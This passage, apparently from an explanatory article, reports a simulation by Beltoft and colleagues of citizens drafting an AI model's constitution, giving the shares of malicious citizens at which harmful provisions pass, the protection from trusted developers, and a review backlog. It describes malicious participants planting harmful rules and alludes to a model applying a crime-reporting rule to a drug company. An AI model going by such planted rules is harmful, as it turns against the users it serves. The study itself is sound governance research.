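which reaches one half when $m$ is about 0.44. If citizens held every seat, that would happen once 44 per cent of them were malicious. With honest developers in half the seats, it takes 87.5 per cent, and with developers in three quarters of the seats it can't happen at all. Chance lets some harmful provisions through earlier, which is why the thresholds in the simulation are lower. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious and developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, practically everything that passed was harmful.

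The protection therefore comes largely from trusted developers, and Beltoft and colleagues say that giving them more seats reduces the citizens' real power. A public that wants its own constitution because it doesn't trust developers would gain little from a safeguard that assumes developers are honest. Real provisions also have no hidden label marking them as harmful or harmless. People might reasonably disagree about whether a rule on reporting crime is harmful, and its effects may become clear only when a model applies it to a case like the drug company's.

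Even when every simulated citizen was honest, the committee could not keep up. It could handle 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting.
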